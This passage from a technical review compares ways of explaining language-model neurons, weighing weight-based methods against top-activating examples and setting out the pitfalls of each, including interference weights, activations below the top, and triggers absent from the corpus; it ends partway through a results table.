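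Deleting channels gives more direct evidence. Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's gate vector by subtracting the vector's component along that channel. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on the inputs that aligned best with the deleted channel, but stayed close to its original value on inputs that belonged to other channels. Some difference is expected from how they assigned the inputs, because deleting a direction lowers the gate product most on the inputs that align with it. But this doesn't explain why the activation almost vanished in one case and hardly changed in the other, so the channels do seem to act separately.

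For output weights, they had the model put the neuron's output vector into words. The prompt repeated items ("cat" to "cat", "135" to "135"), and they inserted the scaled vector in place of the next item and let the model continue. Deleting a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the continuations, while deleting a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average, with large variation. This shows that the vector contains separable concepts that the model can express, but not what happens when the neuron fires, because the experiment inserts the vector before the first layer and at up to 400 times its normal size.

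### A contest with example-based descriptions

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with descriptions from top-activating examples, using 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, a language model summarised 25 gate channels and 25 input channels in at most 50 words, once for positive activations and once for negative ones.

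The first baseline was the set of descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the strongest that used examples alone. For the second, a combined baseline, a language model wrote descriptions from the neuron's 20 top-activating examples and the top tokens of its gate and input projections. In each round, another language model saw one excerpt that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. Each round ran twice, with the order of the descriptions swapped, and counted as a tie if the two choices differed.

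ROTATE did better in nearly every comparison. It beat Choi and colleagues by the most on excerpts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where it won 63–69% of rounds. It also did well on web text from their own held-out set. It nearly tied the combined baseline on the top 100 excerpts and clearly beat it on those ranked 100 to 500. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that descriptions written from extreme examples fit those examples well, while the weights also cover what the neuron does at moderate activations.

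That may be true, but the comparison doesn't separate weights from examples. ROTATE finds the channels without any text, but the language model that described each channel was given the channel's top 50 tokens and up to five excerpts that activate it. With 50 channels, each neuron's description could draw on up to 250 excerpts, while the combined baseline had 20. The larger and more varied set of examples could explain much of the lead at moderate activations. Running the combined baseline with 250 excerpts would test this.

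The judging also favoured descriptions that list many themes. Under the judge's instructions, a description should win if "at least one of its themes correctly explains the highlighted example", and themes that don't fit must not count against it. Since every excerpt activated the neuron, an extra theme could raise a description's chance of winning but never lower it. If each theme independently has a 10% chance of fitting an excerpt, a description with two themes fits 19% of the time and one with eight themes fits 57% of the time.

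The published examples suggest that this mattered. For neuron 6946 in layer 22, ROTATE's description covers sleep, dreaming, restarting, bursting, central locations, suspension and code that filters arrays. It beat a description mainly about sleep on C++ code that looks up a host name. For neuron 496 in layer 12, ROTATE's description covers the word "the", workplace interactions, login, cardinal directions and possibly female names. It won on an excerpt about a cruise ship's dining room. The neuron fired at "the" in that excerpt, a word that occurs in almost any English text.

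Oikarinen and colleagues had already shown that inputs that activate a neuron are not enough to distinguish a correct explanation from one that is too broad. A fairer comparison would include excerpts that don't activate the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but the annotators followed the same instructions.

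ROTATE also assumes that a neuron's parts correspond to words. Some neurons instead adjust the model's confidence or track position in the text, and Avrahamy and colleagues say these functions are outside the method's scope.

### Parts learned from the model's behaviour

Parameter decomposition does not rely on the assumption about words. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A training procedure adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights and only a few are needed at any token. Removing any combination of the others, even the most harmful one, should leave the output unchanged. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. A language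 model rated the parts about as coherent as the features of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer with a larger set of units. But with only the parts marked as needed, the model predicted text no better than the original had after 8–12% of its training. Some parts also seemed to have two unrelated roles, one for strongly positive inputs and one for strongly negative ones, so splitting the weights did not always separate the meanings. The result also depends on the text the procedure uses, because it learns which parts matter by running the model on that text.

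### Models with very few connections

Another option is to train a model whose neurons need less separating. In an ordinary model, every neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which nearly all weights are zero, with only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. Each neuron can then read from only a few entries, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

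Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could still do it with all other units fixed at their average activation. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets for ordinary models that predict code equally well.

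The quotation task needs only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer fires on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. In a task about nested lists, the connections show that the model keeps track of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists incorrectly, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

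The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most capable systems. Some units in the sparse models still have several meanings, especially in the circuits for harder tasks.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues started from tasks they had chosen, so they learned what a weight does for a given task but not whether it does anything else. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from a single MLP weight. They set it to zero, run the model on a body of text, and measure how much the model's predictions change at every token. They collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change and show them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language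 model writes a short rule, as a Python function, for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

The language model writes 100 candidate rules for each weight, and a further experiment scores them. It uses the model's average prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L_zero the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule holds, and L_not is the loss when it is active only where the rule doesn't hold. Then:

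recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_zero − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not − L₀) / (L_zero − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.3408, inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of all tokens.

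The limit of one half is necessary because a rule that always holds would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The limit also stops random rules from scoring well, since one that holds for half of all tokens scores only about 0.5. But it still allows rules that are much too broad. If a weight matters only at "import", the rule "any word in lower case" also gets a perfect score, as long as such words make up less than half of the text. A high score therefore shows that the rule includes the places where the weight matters, but it may also include many others.

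To check that a rule doesn't just fit the text it came from, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided their text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the rules on the first slice and scored them again on the others. A weight counts toward the robust rate, the strictest measure, only if its average score over ten new slices reaches 0.75 and is clearly outside the range of noise.

They tested four models: one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models; a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories; and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The figures are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled.

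| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. The sparse one has about six times as many robustly interpretable weights. The gap would have looked much smaller without new text. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between weights. In Pythia-70m, the share is 47%, so more than half of the variation depends on which text was in the slice.

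Some of the gap could arise because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure and so hard to describe. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared only weights with effects of similar size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects were robustly interpretable.

Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the ranking of the models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the weights that are zero, which make up about 99% of the weights in the Python model. Even in that model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust rule.

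The method explains weights, but every step requires running the model on text, so its evidence doesn't come from the weights alone and it can miss whatever that text doesn't contain. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes then.

The rules also can't express everything. One weight in the quotation circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting rules also refer to the previous eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. A weight that depends on grammar or on the subject of a passage would still count as uninterpretable.

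Where the method works, it can split a neuron that seems to have a single meaning. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights each have their own rule, including separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Its top-activating examples alone would look like a list of numbers, with no sign that different weights respond to different lengths. In the sparse story model, a neuron that fires on speech verbs such as "whispered" divides similarly.

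## When do top-activating examples give the wrong account?

A list of top-activating examples accurately shows where a neuron's activation was highest in one corpus, but it can mislead people who read it as a description of the neuron. An early and well-known case involves BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

### A different pattern in every corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from each source suggest a convincing label for the unit, but the label differs between sources. The top Quora questions asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. The top Wikipedia passages, such as one about Everton's stadium talks on 16 June 2006, opened with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document,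 a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

Unit 221 is one of 768 entries in the vector that BERT computes at a special token in front of each sentence, not an MLP neuron. Programs often use this vector as a summary of the sentence.

To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four corpora and looked for patterns in sets of ten. Some sets were the top sentences for a randomly chosen unit, some were the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 entries), and the rest were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were random.

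| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | The annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-activating sentences are real, since random sets of sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced patterns as often as units did, so a clear pattern in a unit's top-activating sentences is poor evidence that the model uses that unit for anything in particular.

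The units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. This average seems to come from a small sample, because only five of the 25 unit sets came from Quora and so at most five units can have had a set from every corpus. Some patterns may also depend partly on the annotator, since one annotator found patterns in 56% of the directions and another in 92%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is geometric. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a unit's activation is the point's position along one axis. The four corpora occupy different parts of this space, so a simple classifier can identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. Similar sentences also lie close together.

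Suppose there are only two dimensions and the unit measures the first. The Quora sentences furthest along that axis are the song questions, at about (5, 8), and the furthest Wikipedia sentences are the ones with dates, at about (5, −8). Both groups have an activation of about 5. The second coordinate, which the unit doesn't measure, determines what the sentences within each group have in common.

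If this is right, the top sentences in sets with a pattern should resemble each other about as much as they resemble their nearest neighbours in the corpus. A measure of this match, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference fits the explanation, but both numbers are small.

Some units did track the same thing in every corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. Within a single corpus, 23–30% of unit-word combinations showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance, and 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, against almost none by chance. These trends span the whole range of activations, so a reader can't see them in the top ten sentences alone.

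The problem is probably less severe for MLP neurons than this result suggests. The entries of BERT's summary vector are much like those of a residual stream, so it isn't surprising that random directions do just as well. An MLP neuron's nonlinearity makes its direction less arbitrary. But the same mistake is still possible, because a corpus covers only part of what a model can process and similar texts activate a neuron similarly.

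Someone who suspected that an MLP neuron responded to song titles could check whether its input weights align with words for songs, and then with words for dates. Unit 221 couldn't be checked this way, because entries of the summary vector don't have their own input weight vectors.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora, and it is important to keep a separate list of top examples for each. When they compared the ten highest activations from one corpus with the ten highest from another, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would contain sentences from only one corpus, and the pattern from the other would be lost.

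### Most of a neuron's effect lies below the top

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 20 tokens and 1 on 5,000 others. In total, it adds 200 times its output vector across the first group and 5,000 times across the second. A list of the top 20 excerpts shows only the first group.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much images at different activation levels contribute to a unit's overall effect on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They set each unit (one feature map) to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The unit's impact on an image is the average of the two changes, each taken as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring whether the unit had helped or hurt.

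| Images with the highest activation | Share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 matters about 7.6 times as much as an average image, but 100 images are too few to account for much of the total. Two well-known methods of describing units, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, use the top 15 and the top 100 images respectively.

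Setting a unit to zero probably exaggerates the share of the lower activations somewhat. If a unit is moderately active on almost every image, zeroing it removes that constant amount everywhere, even where the unit responds to nothing in particular. Replacing the activation with its average would keep the constant part.

Lower activations can also come from images of a different subject. Oikarinen and Weng divided each unit's range into eight equal bands and looked at which kinds of image fell into each. Unit 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing in its highest bands and to dog-like animals in lower ones. The two subjects may be related, since sled dogs appear in snow, but the descriptions from earlier methods covered only the snow. Another unit responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

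People also find units harder to understand away from the extremes. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the earlier experiments with reference images on 767 units from nine image models (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). They collected more than 130,000 answers, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants again chose which of two new photographs would activate a unit more, and they were right about 80% of the time when the references were photographs.

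In that version, the two new photographs also came from the extremes. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme positions, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at the 95th and 85th. When the reference images were synthetic, accuracy on the less extreme photographs was close to guessing. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

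One objection is that the harder photographs might show a behaviour of the unit that the reference images don't illustrate. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations they examined form a single smooth peak, with no separate group of high values. That doesn't rule out the objection, because the subject a unit responds to can change gradually across a smooth range of activations, as it might for unit 136. But if the objection is correct, it strengthens the case against top-activating examples.

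In language models, the descriptions Avrahamy and colleagues built from weights had their largest lead on excerpts ranked 100 to 500, although a larger supply of examples may explain part of that. In principle, input weights show a neuron's weaker triggers as well as its strong ones. They don't show how often each trigger occurs, so a reader can't use them to determine which one accounts for most of the neuron's firing.

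### Sampling from the whole range

The obvious remedy is to give the explainer examples from several activation levels. In tests on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports significantly higher scores when the examples came from the whole distribution, or in equal numbers from several activation bands, than when they came only from the top. The number of examples mattered little, since going from 10 to 60 raised the scores by just 0.02 to 0.04. Sampling from several levels is now common. *DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing why automated explanations of such features fail, takes five examples from each of four activation bands.

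*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, for neurons that respond to text, explanations written from five of the top 20 samples scored 0.240, while explanations from five random samples scored 0.149. This seems to support using top-activating examples, but the samples used for scoring also came from the top 20, which favours explanations written from those samples. Five samples drawn at random from 23,000 may also include none that activate the neuron strongly. The comparison shows that random samples are a poor substitute for activating ones, but not whether a mix of activation levels would work better than either.

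The scoring has to cover the lower levels as well, as Oikarinen and colleagues argue, or an explanation gets no credit for describing them.

A single phrase may not fit a neuron that changes subject as its activation falls. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. The method fits up to ten concepts and their weights to activations across the whole range. The description of unit 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. An image with a 0.9 probability of skis and a 0.1 probability of a sled gets about 2.5 from the ski and sled terms.

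For units in the last block of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The ablation score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.02 to 0.07, so the new descriptions still miss nearly all of what the units contribute.

### Things that merely accompany the trigger

The toy neuron at the beginning gives feature D a weight of zero, yet D is in every excerpt that contains B, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to D. Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues note that the top images for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show whole birds.

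Adding more examples may not separate two features that usually appear together. If 95% of photographs with feathers also show a beak, the probability that nine such photographs all show a beak is 0.95⁹, or 63%. With 20 photographs, it is still 36%. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that text has the same problem, because most sentences involve several concepts and a unit's top sentences can share one that has nothing to do with the unit.

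Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the problem. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own explanations of the neuron with a description from the method of Choi and colleagues. That description covers names of particular US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater, often after a mention of a university or a state. The *NeuronScope* method produced three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world in any language.

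These explanations make different predictions about ordinary cases. If the neuron responds to any town, it should fire on "Lyon", and if the university matters, it should fire less on "Pullman" in a sentence about a road accident. The listed towns are mostly college towns, so the excerpts can't show whether either prediction is true. Running the model on a few new sentences written to separate the possibilities could test both.

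The input weights can suggest what to test. In a layer as early as the fifth, one could project the neuron's gate and input weights onto the embedding matrix and see whether "university" ranks near the names of towns.

### Triggers that are missing from the corpus

If a trigger occurs once in 20 million tokens on average, a corpus of 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. A neuron's list of top examples will be full anyway, but a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most text, so its list can be empty, in which case researchers call the feature dead.

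Many features can be inactive. Van der Ben and colleagues wanted about 250 features per condition that reached a minimum activation somewhere in their text. To get them, they had to sample 300 features for Pythia-160M and 2,000 for the larger Apertus-8B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some autoencoders for Gemma 2 were dead according to Neuronpedia.

They suspected that some of these features were working and that the corpus lacked the right input. With no examples to work from, they looked for clues in the vocabulary projection of each feature's output vector. They also forced each feature to a high activation on random prompts and noted which tokens' logits changed most.

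For each of 1,850 dead features, they had a language model write 150 sentences based on these output-side descriptions. They also made 1,450 sequences by combining the listed tokens at random, including tokens that the feature suppresses. A feature counted as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it. The prompts revived 62% of the features that read the residual stream (491 features) and 9.1% of those in MLP layers (85 features).

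The experiment shows that "dead" often means "inactive on this corpus". It is less clear how much the descriptions contributed to the successes. In 73% of the successful cases, a two-token prompt was enough, consisting of the marker that opens every text and one token from the list. Almost nothing in ordinary use looks like this, and a feature that fires on such a prompt may not fire on the same word in a sentence. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some would probably succeed by chance. Running the same number of prompts made from unrelated tokens would show how many.

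The method also works only when a feature's effect resembles its trigger, which isn't always the case. The percentages are for learned features and may not carry over to neurons, but the procedure would work on a neuron. If a neuron's output vector pointed to Finnish words, one could write some Finnish and check whether it activated the neuron more strongly than any of its top-activating examples.

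### Activations near or below zero

Listing the examples with a gated neuron's lowest activations as well as its highest still misses some of what the neuron does, because it can also be useful when its gate is nearly closed.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In each layer, they picked the 1% of neurons whose gate products over many tokens were distributed least like a bell curve. Then they set these neurons' negative gate products to zero and left the positive ones alone.

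The intervention looks minor because Swish never goes below about −0.28. When the input product is 3, a negative gate product can produce an activation of at most 0.84 in size, while a gate product of 3 produces 8.6. Activations this small would rarely appear on lists of the highest or lowest activations.

Removing them still did a lot of damage. Applying the change to 2% of the neurons in Llama and Mistral doubled their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Qwen's perplexity doubled at 5%. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. Kong and colleagues also applied the change to the neurons whose gate products were closest to a bell curve. They had to change about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral to match the damage from 1% of the unusual neurons.

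The damage was mostly to grammar. All three models became much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, which did not happen when many ordinary neurons caused the same rise in perplexity. On eight tests of other abilities, Llama's errors rose less with the unusual neurons (about 4 percentage points) than with the ordinary ones (about 11).

This is strong evidence that the range near zero matters, but it concerns groups of neurons, not what any single neuron does. The four lists that Gerstner and Schütze keep for each neuron would at least include examples with a negative gate product. A projection of the input weights also covers both signs equally. Its lowest-ranking tokens indicate what would make the neuron subtract its output vector while the gate is open, and add a little of it while the gate is slightly negative.

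### Several explanations for one neuron

Two recent methods give each neuron several explanations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) starts with 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's activations. A separate model turns each excerpt into a vector representing its meaning, and a standard algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 highest-ranking excerpts.

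A description's score is the probability that a text written to fit it activates the neuron more than a control text does, so guessing gives 0.5. For MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the results were as follows:

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64. PRISM's best description scored much higher, but it was chosen from five, and even the best of five descriptions of other neurons scored 0.65. The average PRISM description was no better than OpenAI's single one. PRISM does find at least one good description for many neurons, but the scores don't show that all five describe something the neuron responds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.71, but all five together averaged 0.52, barely above guessing. PRISM brought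 little or no benefit for sparse autoencoder features.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* fixes the number of clusters at five, so even a neuron with one meaning gets five descriptions. It accounts for this by measuring how similar the five are. For one neuron, nearly all five mention units of time, which suggests a single meaning. The procedure also ranks excerpts by mean activation over 512 tokens, so a single strong activation can count for less than weak activity throughout a text.

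Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope doesn't fix the number of explanations for a neuron in advance. It has a language model write broad explanations from top-activating excerpts, splits these into single conditions, and clusters the conditions. It then rewrites one explanation per cluster in up to five rounds, each time proposing eight new versions and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

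Liu and colleagues applied this method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the explanations raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 over the same method without rewriting, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. This result supports revising explanations against the neuron's activations, but doesn't test whether several explanations predict a neuron better than one. Picking the best of many versions by score also raises the score a little by chance, unless the final measurement uses new text.

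Splitting an explanation can also lose information. According to one of the first drafts, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama fires on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation. Two of them are about comments in code and two others are about faulty or unfinished code, so six may be more than needed.

PRISM and NeuronScope both begin with strongly activating text, and PRISM ignores negative activations. If a meaning appears only at moderate activations, at negative activations, or in text that the corpus lacks, neither method has examples from which to describe it.

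## When do a neuron's weights give the wrong account?

The toy neuron from the beginning has a weight of 0.5 for feature E, but E never makes it fire because E is too weak alone and never occurs with A or B. Someone who reads the weights can check that E is too weak alone, but has to look at text to check that it never occurs with A or B.

### Connections that do nothing

A weight like E's can exist without serving any purpose. It would be zero only if E's direction were exactly at right angles to the neuron's input vector. If the input vector has length 4 and E's direction has length 1, a cosine of 0.125 between them gives E its weight of 0.5, and that cosine is typical for two random directions in 64 dimensions. In a model with superposition, many features will overlap slightly with the neuron's input vector by accident, which gives them interference weights.

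Olah and colleagues studied them in a toy model whose correct weights they knew. It takes the values of 100 features, compresses them into 20 numbers, and tries to recover the original values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Multiplying Wᵀ by W gives a table of connections from every feature to every output. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other 99. But 100 directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so some features must have nonzero connections to other features' outputs.

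A smaller case, with five features placed 72 degrees apart in two dimensions, can be calculated by hand. Each feature has a connection of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to each neighbour's output, and −0.81 to each of the other two. With a bias of −0.31, a single active feature produces 0.69 at its own output and zero at the other four, so the connections of 0.31 and −0.81 have no effect. When several features are active, these connections can cause errors. For example, if two features that aren't neighbours are active, their own outputs drop to zero and the output for the feature between them rises to 0.31.

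Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares the model's weights with the ones it would have if every feature had its own dimension. Under the second, a weight is interference if setting it alone to zero lowers the model's loss or leaves it unchanged, and useful if the loss rises. E's weight is interference by the second definition.

Ignoring small weights does not always separate useful weights from interference. In a second toy model, which stores 128 features in 16 dimensions and has a more complicated target, the two kinds of weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues had seen similar overlap in a real model, but they describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

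A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provided firmer evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the direct connection from each token to each possible next token. The largest connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, this connection favours "utions" after "IN", so the rest of the model has to counteract it to predict "E". Wrong labels can't explain this result, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

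Turner and colleagues scored each connection for effectiveness (roughly, how much the output probabilities would change without it) and for helpfulness (how much the loss would rise without it). The "utions" connection was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". When they sorted by effectiveness instead of size, plausible upper-case continuations topped the list, with "T" first and "E" second.

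The size of a connection is sometimes informative. In the same model, a learned feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections were helpful. Across the whole model, however, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size.

These connections join tokens, positions and transcoder features, not neurons. But a neuron's vocabulary projection also consists of dot products with token vectors that share a limited number of dimensions. A token could therefore appear near the top of a neuron's list for the same reason that "utions" topped the list for "IN".

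### Weighting connections by how often they are used

One remedy is to multiply each connection by a measure of how often its two ends are active together. Researchers at Anthropic proposed such a measure in 2025, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. They designed it for pairs of transcoder features, but for a ReLU neuron it would be:

weighted connection = weight × (average of feature × neuron) / (average of neuron)

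Here "feature" and "neuron" mean their activations at the same token, and the averages are over a corpus. Suppose A occurs without B on 10 tokens, B without A on 100, and E on 50. D accompanies every B, as before. The toy neuron's activation is 2 for A alone and 1 for B alone, so its activations add up to 120.

| Feature | Weight | Factor from the corpus | Weighted connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20/120 | 0.50 |
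| B | 2 | 100/120 | 1.67 |
| D | 0 | 100/120 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The result is zero for both D and E, although we could not rule out D from top-activating examples alone or E from weights alone. It also shows that B accounts for more of the neuron's activity on this corpus than A, even though B has a smaller weight.

However, weighting makes the result depend on a corpus again. In a corpus without A, the neuron's strongest trigger would get a weighted connection of zero. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, consider this a limit on TWERA's reliability, because the weighted values often differ greatly from the original weights. Some extremely small weights rank high after weighting because the features they connect are often active together, so the method does more than remove interference.

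TWERA also misses inhibition. If a feature has a strong negative weight and always keeps the neuron inactive, the two are never active together, and the weighted connection is zero. In a gated neuron, positive and negative activations can cancel in the average that the formula divides by, so one would have to calculate TWERA separately for each sign.

Effectiveness handles inhibition better, but Turner and colleagues needed about 537 million tokens to estimate it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 connections were helpful on average, so discarding interference still leaves tens of millions of connections to explain, even in this tiny model.

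### Input that arrives through attention

A projection onto the embedding matrix covers only the current token, but attention may bring in much of a neuron's input from earlier ones. For a plain neuron and one head, the contribution of an earlier token s is:

contribution = attention to s × (w_in · what the head copies from s)

If the second factor is 4, the contribution is 0.2 when the head gives s an attention of 0.05, and 3.6 when the attention is 0.9. A neuron with a bias of −1 and no other input would fire only in the second case. The weights determine how a head transforms what it copies, but the amount of attention depends on the text.

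The direct weights are misleading for one of the transcoder features that Turner and colleagues examined. The feature fires strongly only on line breaks, mostly inside blocks of declarations in program code. Its largest positive direct weights are for positions in the text, and its weight for the line break is only weakly positive. But the same positions also contribute through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant amount. Someone who read only the direct weights would therefore wrongly conclude that the feature detects position.

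The feature gets its signal from attention to tokens that are common in code, such as "public". Spaces and other blank tokens also receive this signal, but their strongly negative direct weights usually stop the feature from firing on them. The most informative direct weights are therefore these negative ones.

### Tokens proposed by weights and checked by the model

Golimblevskaia and colleagues built WeightLens, a method for cases where context matters less. It describes transcoder features, each of which has one vector for reading from the residual stream and one for writing to it.

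The method first projects a feature's input vector onto the embedding matrix and keeps the tokens that score above the rest by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 Small and 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It then looks for unusually strong connections from features in earlier layers and adds the tokens that describe those features. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature. A standard language tool merges different forms of the same word. The method can also add tokens that the feature promotes to the description, but it has no way to check them.

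The method needs no corpus or explainer model. But its last step runs the model being studied, so the finished description doesn't come from the weights alone, and the transcoders it uses were trained on text.

WeightLens found at least one working token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond to specific contexts, but it didn't drop in GPT-2's middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the newer models encode position, but they didn't test this.

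They used FADE's measures to score about 250 Gemma features in each of ten layers. One set of example-based descriptions came from Neuronpedia. A language model wrote the other set, which they call MaxAct*, from 15 of each feature's top 1,000 excerpts in a corpus of 2.3 billion tokens. The table gives averages over the ten layers.

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
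| WeightLens, triggers only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
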